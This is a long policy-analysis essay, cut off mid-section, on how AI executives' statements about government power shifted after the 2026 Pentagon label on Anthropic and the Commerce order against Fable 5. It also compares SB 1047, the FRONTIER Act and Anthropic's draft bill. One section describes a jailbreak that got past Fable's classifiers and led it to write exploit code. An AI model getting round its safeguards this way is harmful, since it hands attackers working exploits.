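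Altman loses nothing by saying that a public project might have been better but is unlikely. The remark may even help him, because it makes him look like a reluctant owner of great power without giving anyone a reason to take that power away. He made his March remark in a public discussion of military contracts, a setting that also favored kind words about government. Amodei's "very strange" remark was equally safe for him, because he also rejected the obvious remedy.

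An executive who sincerely supported public ownership of AI could back a bill to create a public laboratory, or offer the laboratory models and staff. OpenAI's 2018 charter came close to such an offer. It promised that if a safety-minded project was near to building AGI before OpenAI, the company would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A government project could qualify, and keeping the promise would then hurt OpenAI's business, but nobody has started such a project.

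Altman's proposal to donate shares is better evidence than his March remark. He first made it in private in early 2025, so he wasn't performing for the public, and the donation would cost OpenAI's owners something. But he may have been seeking the protection that Zuckerman describes, and a gift of shares would leave the company in private hands.

### What would change their minds

Neither Altman nor Amodei named an event in these remarks that would lead him to accept a takeover. The closest Altman came to a condition was his view that government ownership of infrastructure makes sense if the government also keeps the profits. He made no exceptions to his view that OpenAI should fail if it can't fix its mistakes, so a request for a rescue would contradict it.

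Amodei objects to unchecked power. In June he asked for limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would address part of his objection, but he didn't say he would accept state ownership if Congress passed them. Sacks left even less room for state ownership, since his fear of a government AI would apply to any administration. Friar changed her public position within hours, and the only news in between was the reaction to her first statement.

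Schneier and Sanders said the time to nationalize AI companies would come if the market rejected them. Investors bought Anthropic's shares when it listed in November 2026, so Anthropic does not meet that condition.

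## Two government actions against Anthropic and what executives said afterwards

The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026, but instead penalized the company by labeling it a "supply-chain risk". In June, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. Each action changed the company's interests within days, while Amodei still ran it, Trump was still president and the technology was much the same. Researchers look for such events, called natural experiments, so they can compare what a person said just before and just after.

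If Amodei's opinion of government simply followed his company's interest, it should have fallen after each action, but it could also have fallen because the action gave him evidence about officials, as it would a fair-minded observer. It is more useful to ask which part of state capacity he came to doubt and whether he kept asking for officials to have more power.

### The Pentagon's label

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later insisted on using Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

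In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 26, 2026), Amodei refused to drop the exceptions. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and could pick another supplier. He pointed out that its threats contradicted each other, since the label would mark Anthropic as a danger to national security, while invoking the Defense Production Act would imply that Claude was essential to it.

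The next day, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says 'we are patriotic Americans'*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the label, which no American company had received before and which stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Within hours, the Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI.

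The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was illegal because the Pentagon was punishing the company for its criticism. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on November 20 that the court would agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s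 Case Next?*, 2026).

The judges were deciding whether the label was legal, not whether it was wise. Their disagreement still matters for judging Amodei, because it shows that his complaint of retaliation had some basis but was open to dispute. Amodei feared that officials would misuse a capable model, and the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would secretly cripple it.

### Amodei before and after the label

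Amodei doubted the government's restraint before the Pentagon acted, so its label can't have caused that doubt, though it gave him an example to cite. He had refused the Pentagon's terms partly because officials can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, and AI could combine them into a profile of anyone.

CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* shows that Amodei's criticism was limited even hours after Hegseth's announcement. He called the government's action "retaliatory and punitive". Officials had so far announced it only on social media, and the interviewer asked what that implied about their ability to handle major national security issues. Amodei replied that he didn't want to make this about "this particular administration". He declined to call officials incompetent on the day they did his company the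 most harm, but he still hoped for a deal and so had a good reason to be polite.

Amodei did make one claim about expertise, saying that generals understand aircraft because aircraft have existed for a long time, whereas Anthropic is "a good judge of what our models can do reliably". The claim suits a seller who wants to set terms, but it is probably true, because the maker of a new product sees more of its failures than a customer does. It supports only the exception for autonomous weapons, which Amodei justified partly by saying that current models are unreliable. Whether the state should watch its citizens is a question of law and values, in which Anthropic has no special expertise.

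On that question he deferred to Congress, which he called "not the fastest moving body in the world". Until Congress acted, he said, Anthropic would keep to its own limits. The interviewer objected that if AI kept accelerating, the government would never catch up. Amodei answered that "there's only catching up once", because the issues were few. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking ability raised an issue that neither of his two exceptions covered.

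Anthropic lost something by refusing, though the contract itself was small. Even if the Pentagon had paid all $200 million in one year, that would have been less than 3% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's October 2025 pace. The larger risks were that defense contractors would drop Claude and that the White House would stay hostile. Amodei told CBS that the impact was "fairly small", but a chief executive has reason to reassure nervous customers. Overall, the refusal is fair evidence that he meant what he said about surveillance and weapons.

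He was more conciliatory within a week. On March 5, Amodei (2026) announced in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic would go to court, but also wrote that the company had "much more in common" with the department than differences. He apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post, which he said did not reflect his "careful or considered views". A chief executive writing to staff has less reason to flatter officials but more reason to rally employees on a bad day, so the leaked post is no more reliable a guide to his opinion than the apology.

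Three months later, Amodei asked Congress to let the government block dangerous models. This seems to conflict with the interest explanation, since he wanted to give a new power to officials who had just punished his company. But a self-interested company might also want such a law, because officials who act under a statute usually have to give reasons and face appeals. Those protections help a company more when officials dislike it, as they disliked Anthropic after February.

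### Altman and the rival contract

Altman commented on the dispute while he was renegotiating OpenAI's own terms with the Pentagon. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". He also wrote that he was "terrified" of AI companies behaving as if they outranked the government. On March 5 he told an investment conference, "The government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?*

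The two views are compatible, since a person can think that elected officials should prevail over companies but should do so by passing laws rather than by blacklisting a supplier. Altman's criticism is the more informative of the two because OpenAI was gaining from Anthropic's exclusion and was still bargaining with the department he criticized. But OpenAI also had a reason to fear the precedent, since the Pentagon could use the same label against any contractor that refused its terms. Some OpenAI employees were also upset about the deal, and Altman may have spoken well of Anthropic for their benefit.

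Altman's deference was selective. In the same session he pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". That pledge limits what the company will do for the government, and it resembles one of the two limits that Amodei had refused to drop. Altman also said it was "bad for society" for companies to stop working with the government because they dislike whoever is in charge. But Amodei had objected to two uses and had offered to keep supplying the government for all others.

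In June, OpenAI asked Congress for a law under which federal testers could not block a release. When it helped him defend a contract, Altman said that government should be more powerful than companies. That belief would support letting the government block releases, but his company did not apply it to the rule that would have hurt the company most.

Gizmodo argued that Altman meant Trump's government when he said "government", and that he would feel differently once Trump left office. His record on this is mixed, since he wanted officials to be able to license models when Biden was president but no longer wanted that under Trump.

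### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer because its users search for security holes to repair them. Amodei published his proposal to let the government block dangerous AI on June 10, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and the Commerce Department acted on June 12.

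The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed the events in *The week that changed AI*. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On the evening of June 12, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model.

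American export rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so the letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night.

The two sides disagreed about nearly everything else. Most of the table's information comes from anonymous officials and people close to Anthropic, who spoke to Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

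| Point in dispute | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Officials said this release would be the first test of the June executive order | The company gave notice several times and nobody objected |
| What the jailbreak exposed | Dangerous hacking abilities of the underlying model | Minor flaws that weaker models could also find |
| Warning on June 12 | Officials spent hours trying to get Fable withdrawn | A 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes and no details |
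| The company's response | It brushed off the concern and said Amodei was away at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, executives were in touch within 15 minutes, and nobody refused to fix anything |
| Cause of the order | Anthropic's "recklessness" | A misunderstanding |

Anyone with Amazon's report could check the technical part of the dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the jailbreak led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so her opinion may not be representative, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made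 a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

The administration had a better case than its anonymous remarks suggest. Anthropic itself had judged Fable too dangerous to sell without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argued that if people could easily get past those safeguards, Fable might pose the kind of risk that would justify government action against any other technology. Amazon found a gap within days of the launch. Even if that gap posed little danger itself, it was evidence that the safeguards might be weak elsewhere, and nobody in Washington could know that evening whether there were worse gaps.

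Trust between the government and Anthropic was already poor. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users after officials approved an earlier version. Officials suspected one, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off the telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

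### Who judged the risk

According to the same report, the National Security Agency (NSA), which has its own expert hackers, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable went on sale. So the order was probably not just a panicked reaction to Jassy's call. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July, "It wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks.

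But Kessler did not show that technical staff had evaluated the jailbreak. He said no interagency review had taken place and that this kind of letter didn't require one. When a representative asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the testing office elsewhere in the department. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that CAISI was holding technical meetings in Washington, but that was on June 18, six days after the letter. The same report described the Treasury and the national cyber director's office clashing over who should lead, while technical advisers left.

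CAISI was in a good position to know the model, because Anthropic had been working with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards by attacking them. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards in place before and after the order and agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If so, Lutnick sent his letter before his own department's experts had given their opinion, or against it. Only Anthropic has made this claim, though a false statement about a federal agency would be risky. CAISI's silence doesn't confirm the claim, because the Center for AI Safety cites reports that officials had told CAISI earlier that month to stop publishing its evaluations.

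The government had people who could judge the jailbreak, but there is no public evidence that the order depended on their judgment. The problem was procedure more than a lack of expertise. Hiring more testers would not have prevented it unless someone was required to consult them first.

### Anthropic's objections and the truce

On the night it withdrew the models, Anthropic published a *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

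Anthropic made a weaker argument when it wrote that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments", since every model has such gaps. That would be true if the government applied the rule to every model, but an official told Axios that other models fell below the bar Mythos had set and so did not worry the administration. Anthropic's better argument was that the jailbreak had not given anyone Mythos-level abilities.

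The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Lutnick dropped the license requirement in return for promises to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

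Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" implies licensing, though Trump's June 2 order had disclaimed any authority to license models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, concluded that the United States was running "essentially a licensing regime" while denying it. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process.

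Anthropic's tone became friendlier. In its June 30 post, it promised early access for government testers, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. It had recently filed to list its shares, and Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the White House could hinder the listing. But Anthropic still asked for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to every developer, which implied that the June order had been neither.

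### Other executives after June

Jassy's warning is the closest thing in the episode to a statement against interest, because it hurt a company in which Amazon held a large stake. The account of the call comes from Amazon's own sources, who said he was worried about every company's frontier models. If their account is accurate, he described an industry-wide problem and the government acted against one company. Amazon would not discuss its conversations with officials, and Jassy did not say publicly how well officials had handled the warning.

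Altman said nothing publicly about the order while it was in force. Within weeks, the administration pressed his own company, OpenAI, to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI released them widely only after saying it had received a green light. In Smillie (2026), *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, he approved of government testing provided it is "understandable, fair and quick". He guessed that the next release would go more smoothly.

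Altman had just waited for something close to the prior approval he once called disastrous, and he said it was good if certain conditions were met. He may have learned that the process was tolerable. But the industry had also just seen the government force a company to withdraw its best product, and one person told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House."

Fear of this kind makes praise less informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that before June an executive who thought the process was good would have praised it with probability 0.8, and one who thought it was bad with probability 0.3. Praise would have raised a listener's belief that the process was good from 50% to 73%. If fear of officials raises those probabilities to 0.9 and 0.7, praise raises that belief only to 56%. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's warm words on June 30. Criticism is more informative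 when it is risky.

Altman's conditions were nearly the same as Anthropic's, although the companies disagreed about whether officials should have a veto. Their agreement is weak evidence, because every developer wants approval to be quick and predictable. People with no models to sell are more reliable sources. Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR.AI told Axios, in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), that things felt "very ad hoc". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

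David Sacks, by then a member of the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the issue "should be easily resolved" and that it was up to Anthropic to act next. Two months later he warned that a new AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI". He did not explain why regulation by an agency with published rules would be worse than receiving a letter with a 90-minute deadline.

### Expertise or restraint

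The table compares what Anthropic and Amodei said about each part of state capacity after the two actions.

| Part of state capacity | After the February label | After the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Anthropic knows best how reliable its own models are | The order lacked a basis in technical facts; CAISI's testers are competent |
| Speed | Congress is slow | Officials acted within hours and gave too little notice |
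| Legal authority | Hegseth claimed more power than the law gives him | The power to block should come from a statute |
| Restraint | The Pentagon was punishing a company for disagreeing | Rules should apply equally to all developers |

In February, Anthropic mainly doubted the government's restraint. In June, it mostly objected to procedure, calling the order a misunderstanding and not accusing officials of bad faith. Amodei did not respond to either action by saying that the government lacked the skill to judge AI models, though the June order gave him an obvious opportunity.

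The June order also contradicts the common claim among executives that government is too slow for AI, which Altman and Amodei had both made. The Commerce Department imposed a license requirement three days after launch. Congress is slow, but the executive branch can act quickly, and executives who call government slow without distinguishing the two leave out the branch that forced Anthropic to withdraw its products.

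### Self-interest or fair evidence

Anthropic would have objected to almost any order that took its best product off the market, so its objection alone is weak evidence that the order was unfair. But despite its stake in the outcome, the company was also the best-placed witness to how officials had behaved.

One way to tell a self-serving complaint from a fair one is to check whether the company set out its standard before the action it complains about. Anthropic's framework of June 10 already tied blocking to outside evaluations and a significant risk of catastrophe, so the company did not invent those conditions on June 12. But it wrote the four criteria it now proposes for grading jailbreaks after the dispute. One of them is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and Amazon's jailbreak would score low on it.

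Another test is whether Anthropic would accept a block that followed fair rules. The Atlantic Council suggests public criteria, a written finding of broad and ongoing harm sent to Congress within 48 hours, a right to appeal, and expiry after 30 days. It concedes that the Fable restriction might have happened anyway. A company that objects only to misuse of the power to block should accept a block under those rules, even an expensive one. The limits a later draft bill would put on that power are a further test.

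It would also help to know whether Anthropic defends its rivals, as Altman briefly defended one of his in March. If the Commerce Department takes an OpenAI model off the market with 90 minutes' notice and Amodei calls it prudent, his June objections will look like self-interest.

The best evidence so far is what Amodei asked for afterwards. Anthropic repeated its support for a blocking power on June 12, but this is weak evidence, because dropping the idea two days after proposing it would have been embarrassing. By November he could have quietly dropped it. Instead he proposed that officials or licensed testers be able to stop even training inside a company. Two bad experiences with officials had not reduced the power he wanted them to have, though they may explain why he put so much emphasis on procedure and on private testers.

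### How far two events can be generalized

Both actions targeted the same company under the same president, and they were not independent. The Pentagon dispute had damaged relations with the White House before June, so officials may have treated Fable more harshly than another company's model. Anthropic also helped bring about the February action by refusing the contract terms, so that action is not a clean natural experiment, which requires the change to come from outside.

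By June, Amodei was suing the government and preparing to sell shares, and lawyers had reason to check everything he published about either. His public statements after the two actions are therefore more guarded than his earlier ones, which makes it harder to tell whether his opinion of officials fell.

The two events can show that one executive kept asking for government power after officials had used theirs against his company, but not that Zuckerberg or Musk would do the same. The GPT-5.6 delay is the nearest comparison, but it was milder, and OpenAI had better relations with the administration. An equally sudden order against a company the White House likes would be more informative, especially if its chief executive had opposed a government veto until then.

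## Letters, consultation responses and draft bills

Officials used their powers against Anthropic twice in 2026, and Amodei still wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. In September his company drafted a bill that would grant this power, but in a much narrower form than his essays described. Anyone who writes to a legislator about a particular bill has to be exact about details that a speech can leave out and that determine how much a rule burdens a company, such as which models it covers, who makes the decision and how strong the evidence has to be.

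### OpenAI and the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have to document them, manage their risks and check that they comply with the law before selling them. In 2022, European lawmakers considered classifying general-purpose systems as high-risk regardless of their use.

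OpenAI wrote in a seven-page white paper sent to European officials in September 2022 that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," though it granted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. It also opposed an amendment that would have counted a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It said a separate duty to tell people they were dealing with AI was enough.

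OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's Senate testimony and before ChatGPT existed, but the public learned of it in June 2023, when Billy Perrigo published it in Time after a freedom-of-information request. Altman had just spent weeks touring the world and calling for AI regulation, so OpenAI seemed to be saying one thing in public and another in private. But he had also objected publicly during the tour. In London in May 2023 he said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave.

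OpenAI still argued differently in Brussels, where it wanted regulators to look at how customers used a model, than in Washington, where Altman wanted powerful enough models to require a license whatever their use. Either principle is defensible, and a law could combine them. But as OpenAI applied them, both left the products it was then selling outside the strictest rules.

Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Time that OpenAI's message amounted to "trust us to self-regulate". That is a little unfair, because OpenAI accepted in the white paper that the law should cover high-risk uses. But most of the duties would have fallen on its customers, who know less than OpenAI does about how the model behaves. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same division of duties.

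The European Parliament's version of June 2023 gave the makers of general-purpose systems a shorter list of duties, which OpenAI supported, and did not treat the systems as high-risk in themselves. The final law of 2024 presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", and so needs closer supervision, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 is a better test than the 2023 Senate hearing because the legislature was likely to pass it. Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. In the July 2024 version, a plan had to describe its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them and state when the developer would shut a model down completely. *Re: Anthropic's Suggested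 SB 1047 Amendments*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, describes these provisions and adds that the state's attorney general could have sued to enforce any part of the bill.

Anthropic offered that month to support the bill if legislators changed it. The main request in its letter was to "greatly narrow the scope of pre-harm enforcement". The state could still sue a company that had no safety plan, lied about it or failed to follow it, or whose model posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Otherwise each company would decide what its plan contained. If a disaster happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

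The company also asked legislators to remove the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have overseen the law. It wrote that the field needed "iteration and experimentation, not prescriptive enforcement". It also questioned officials' expertise, warning that state agencies might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe, though the office it wanted removed might have developed some of that expertise. A year earlier, Amodei had told the Senate nearly the opposite, that government should take authority first and build expertise as it went.

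Anthropic's proposal relied on companies' fear of lawsuits, which works less well as disasters get bigger. A company worth $20 billion can lose no more than that, so its owners have no more to fear from a $200 billion disaster than from a $20 billion one. Insurance and criminal law can partly make up for this. Checks before any harm occurs would do more if the officials were competent, but Anthropic doubted that they were.

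Legislators made many of the changes in August, including the removal of the new office. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was substantially improved and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain of this. His support was lukewarm, but Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, and it would have placed some burden on Anthropic. Critics have since accused the company of weakening a good bill. Its defenders answer that the original had no chance of becoming law and that Anthropic was trying to turn it into a weaker bill that could pass. Newsom vetoed the weaker bill, but this doesn't settle the dispute, since he might have vetoed the original as well.

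OpenAI sent its letter to Senator Wiener in the same week. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the rules for frontier models should be "shaped and implemented at the federal level", and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized what the bill required. He also pointed out that leaving the state would not exempt a company from the bill, which applied to any company doing business there.

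Kwon had a reasonable case that the federal government knows more than California's about weapons and foreign threats. But no federal bill with similar duties was close to passing, so granting his request would have left OpenAI with no binding rules for some time. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote of Altman that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". Their claim was accurate for SB 1047 but less so by 2026, when OpenAI endorsed four California bills.

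### The submissions of March 2025

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should include, and received more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all replied in March, about six weeks after Trump took office. Because they answered the same question for the same officials at about the same time, timing and audience explain little of the difference between their answers.

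| Company | Rules for developers | Where it wanted a more active government | Where it wanted less |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary cooperation with a federal office | Data centers and energy; export of American AI | State AI laws; copyright limits on training |
| Google | Voluntary federal tests | Research money; energy; a better-staffed export bureau | State frontier-model laws; copyright limits; liability for other people's misuse; export rules that burden cloud companies |
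| Anthropic | Federal testing for national security, with no duty to pass | Tighter chip export controls; security at AI laboratories; 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | Slow permits for power and data centers |

OpenAI proposed that companies get relief from what it called "overly burdensome state laws" in exchange for working voluntarily with a federal office. It justified this by the race with China, whose developers do not have to follow the laws of fifty states. The argument has some merit, but it applies to every cost an American company bears, including taxes and the minimum wage, and OpenAI did not say what should limit it.

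Google wanted to limit its responsibility for what other people do with its models, arguing that a developer often can't see how customers use them. OpenAI had made a similar argument to European officials in 2022. The argument holds for models that customers run themselves, but less so for models that run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor for abuse, as most large companies do.

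The companies' positions on export controls matched their commercial interests. Anthropic wanted tighter controls, while Google, itself an American cloud provider, complained of the burden on such providers. Anthropic sold no chips abroad, and tighter controls hurt Chinese developers that compete with it. But Anthropic has also long feared authoritarian governments with powerful AI, and it later gave up revenue from Chinese-controlled customers, so conviction explains its request at least as well as commercial interest does.

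None of the three companies asked for a rule that would let officials stop a release. This fits what OpenAI and Google were saying in public. Anthropic's omission is more notable because it told the White House that AI with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked for a government able to test such systems, but did not ask the government to act on the results. In June 2025 Amodei argued in a newspaper for a federal transparency rule, which Anthropic had not pressed for when it wrote to the White House in March. The most likely reason is that it was writing to Trump's staff.

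### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

Members of Congress now compare other proposals with the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, which would have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The bill defines the measures as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

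The Commerce Department would license these auditors. To get a license, an auditor would have to submit its test methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It could lose the license if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

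The Secretary could then suspend a model, including one that the developer was still training or using only inside the company. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives published sets out the steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
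2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
4. Each renewal, for up to 90 more days, needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

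A company could therefore lose the use of its model for 135 days on one set of findings. For the first 45 of those days, no court could review the order unless the company claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. After that the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, not just because the judge would have decided differently.

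A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or by evading control.

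The bill would also bind officials. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the procedure as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The president could not use another statute to avoid the procedure unless Congress had written that statute to refer to it. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June, the Institute for Law & AI called for federal legislation to replace what it described as a "de facto licensing regime". Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have received a written basis for the order, criteria for lifting it and a hearing.

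It would not fully fix the weakness of the June order, which was issued without public evidence that the government's own testers had been consulted. The Secretary must consult the new under secretary for AI security but needn't agree with that official. A provisional order can also be issued before anyone has written a technical assessment, so an administration with a grudge could shut a model down for six weeks on a preliminary view.

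The bill also relies heavily on an office that does not exist. Its most important question of state capacity is who licenses the auditors, because the bill gives licensed auditors immunity from almost all lawsuits. A victim of a disaster would have to prove an auditor's willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so fear of losing the license is nearly the only thing that would keep auditors strict. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes the bill for saying so little about the officials who could revoke a license.

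### What Anthropic's draft would change

Politico made Anthropic's version public on October 16, 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text marked confidential and last edited on September 29. It has no sponsor, an empty findings section and blanks where some penalties should be. The text does not name Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, confirmed that Anthropic had shared it with a small number of congressional offices.

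| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count as frontier? | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Who evaluates? | Auditors that Commerce licenses and can strike off | Evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who can block? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce asks it to |
| On what showing? | A preliminary view, then a written finding | A case that Commerce makes to the judge, who owes it no deference |
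| For how long? | 45 days, then 90 at a time | 45 days at first |
| What counts as a catastrophe? | More than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| What can't states do? | Add duties on safety disclosure, audits or incident reports | The same, and suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Both texts allow a first suspension of 45 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to stop before disputing the suspension, while under Anthropic's draft the government would have to win the dispute before the company stopped. If a leading model brings in $400 million a month, the invented figure used in earlier sections, those 45 days are worth $600 million.

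Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft tells the court to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that it does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Most judges would consider that harm anyway. But if a judge compared expected losses in dollars, a $600 million loss to the company would outweigh a $1 billion disaster unless the disaster was more than 60% likely. For a $100 billion disaster, the threshold falls to 0.6%, so the decision would depend heavily on how bad a disaster the government could persuade the judge to imagine.

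The evaluators are an even weaker point. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that without licensing they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that a company could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That condition does not address Bullock's concern, because an evaluator known for strictness would still lose the next contract. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would also choose their own auditors, but only from a list from which the government could remove auditors.

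Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry", mainly because of what it would do to the states. He thinks it would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model. His case is strong for state courts and legislatures, because the draft would stop them from suspending a model over catastrophic risk and the FRONTIER Act has no such provision. His case is weaker for the federal government. Cimino says the draft leaves export controls alone, and an export-control letter took Fable offline.

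Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act but said it was better on security at AI companies, failures to contain a model, and AI that automates AI research. The draft would also cover more models. Because it keeps the June framework's $500 million revenue threshold, it would require outside evaluation of some medium-sized companies that the FRONTIER Act would exempt, though a lenient evaluator would not burden them much.

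Hashim's most serious criticism is that, under the draft, only Congress could have strengthened the rules later. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or decided what counts as a safe model, and states could not have stepped in. Amodei had complained in June about how slowly Congress acts.

### The draft beside the June framework

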